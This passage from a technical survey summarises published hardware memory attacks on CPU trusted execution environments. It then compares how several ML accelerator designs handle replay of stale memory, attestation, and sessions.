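Researchers have used cheap equipment to attack commercial CPUs that lack these protections. De Meulemeester and colleagues put the cost of BadRAM at about $10. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM, says the hardware for that attack costs under 50 euros. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on the setup for TEE.fail, while earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a setup.

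| Attack | Protection attacked | Missing property | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | SEV-SNP | integrity and freshness | broken attestation |
| Battering RAM | server SGX, SEV-SNP | integrity and freshness | access to read and change SGX memory |
| WireTap | server SGX | ciphertext that changes with every write | extracted attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | server SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | ciphertext that changes with every write | extracted attestation and signing keys |

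BadRAM and Battering RAM are better evidence about replay than WireTap and TEE.fail because they interfere with the contents of memory. The Battering RAM researchers say the attack allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (The Hacker News, 2025). WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory and exploit repeated ciphertexts. Using a version number in both the encryption and the MAC addresses both replay and repeated ciphertexts.

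Intel also reports that the security company Fortanix disclosed a potential attack using hardware that can replay memory. Intel says its cryptographic integrity mode adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which make two addresses refer to the same memory. But the mode still accepts old data at its original address.

None of these attacks targeted an accelerator that derives its version numbers. MGX should withstand both replay and ciphertext dictionary attacks. TNPU would reject old tensors only if its table was current, and it would still reveal when data repeats.

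The attacks on attestation matter even if the accelerator's memory is secure. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can imitate the CPU enclave that MGX and TNPU rely on, and the user may then send the attacker the model and private inputs. GuardNN has no CPU enclave for an attacker to imitate. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar attestation problem with NVIDIA's confidential computing by running GPU workloads outside any TEE while still passing attestation.

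### Comparing the designs

The last table applies the tests to four accelerator designs and to the tree in the original SGX. "Argued" means the paper gives a security argument or specifies the mechanism that rejects the replay. "Assumed" means the result depends on a condition the paper takes for granted. "Inferred" means the result follows from the published design, but the paper doesn't discuss the case. None of the four accelerator papers contains a formal proof that covers all these cases, so "argued" is the strongest label. GuardNN's column is for the mode with integrity protection.

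| Attacker restores | Original SGX tree | MGX | GuardNN | TNPU | Seculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tile within a run | rejected | rejected (argued) | rejected with the correct read counter (argued) | rejected (argued) | rejected at the end of the layer (argued), except for a gap in repeated reads (inferred) |
| Old tile and the number needed to read it | rejected | no number in DRAM to restore (argued) | accepted with the old read counter, but visible in the signed record (inferred) | rejected with a CPU tree (assumed), accepted without one (inferred) | no number in DRAM to restore (argued) |
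| Output of a failed first attempt | rejected | rejected if the kernel uses a higher number (assumed) | rejected with the correct read counter (inferred) | rejected if the application increments the table (assumed) | rejected, because a reboot changes the key (inferred) |
| Weights from before an update | rejected | rejected if the kernel raises VN_W (assumed) | rejected, because `SetWeight` raises the counter (argued) | rejected if the application raises the number (assumed) | rejected if the chip has a trusted total for the new weights (inferred) |
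| Data from before a restart | rejected, because the keys change | rejected, because the keys change (inferred) | rejected, because the key changes (argued) | depends on whether the MAC key changes (inferred) | rejected, because the key changes (inferred) |
| Whole saved session | accepted if the root is saved with it | accepted without a separate count of saves (inferred) | no instruction saves a session | accepted without a separate count of saves (inferred) | no published way to save a session |
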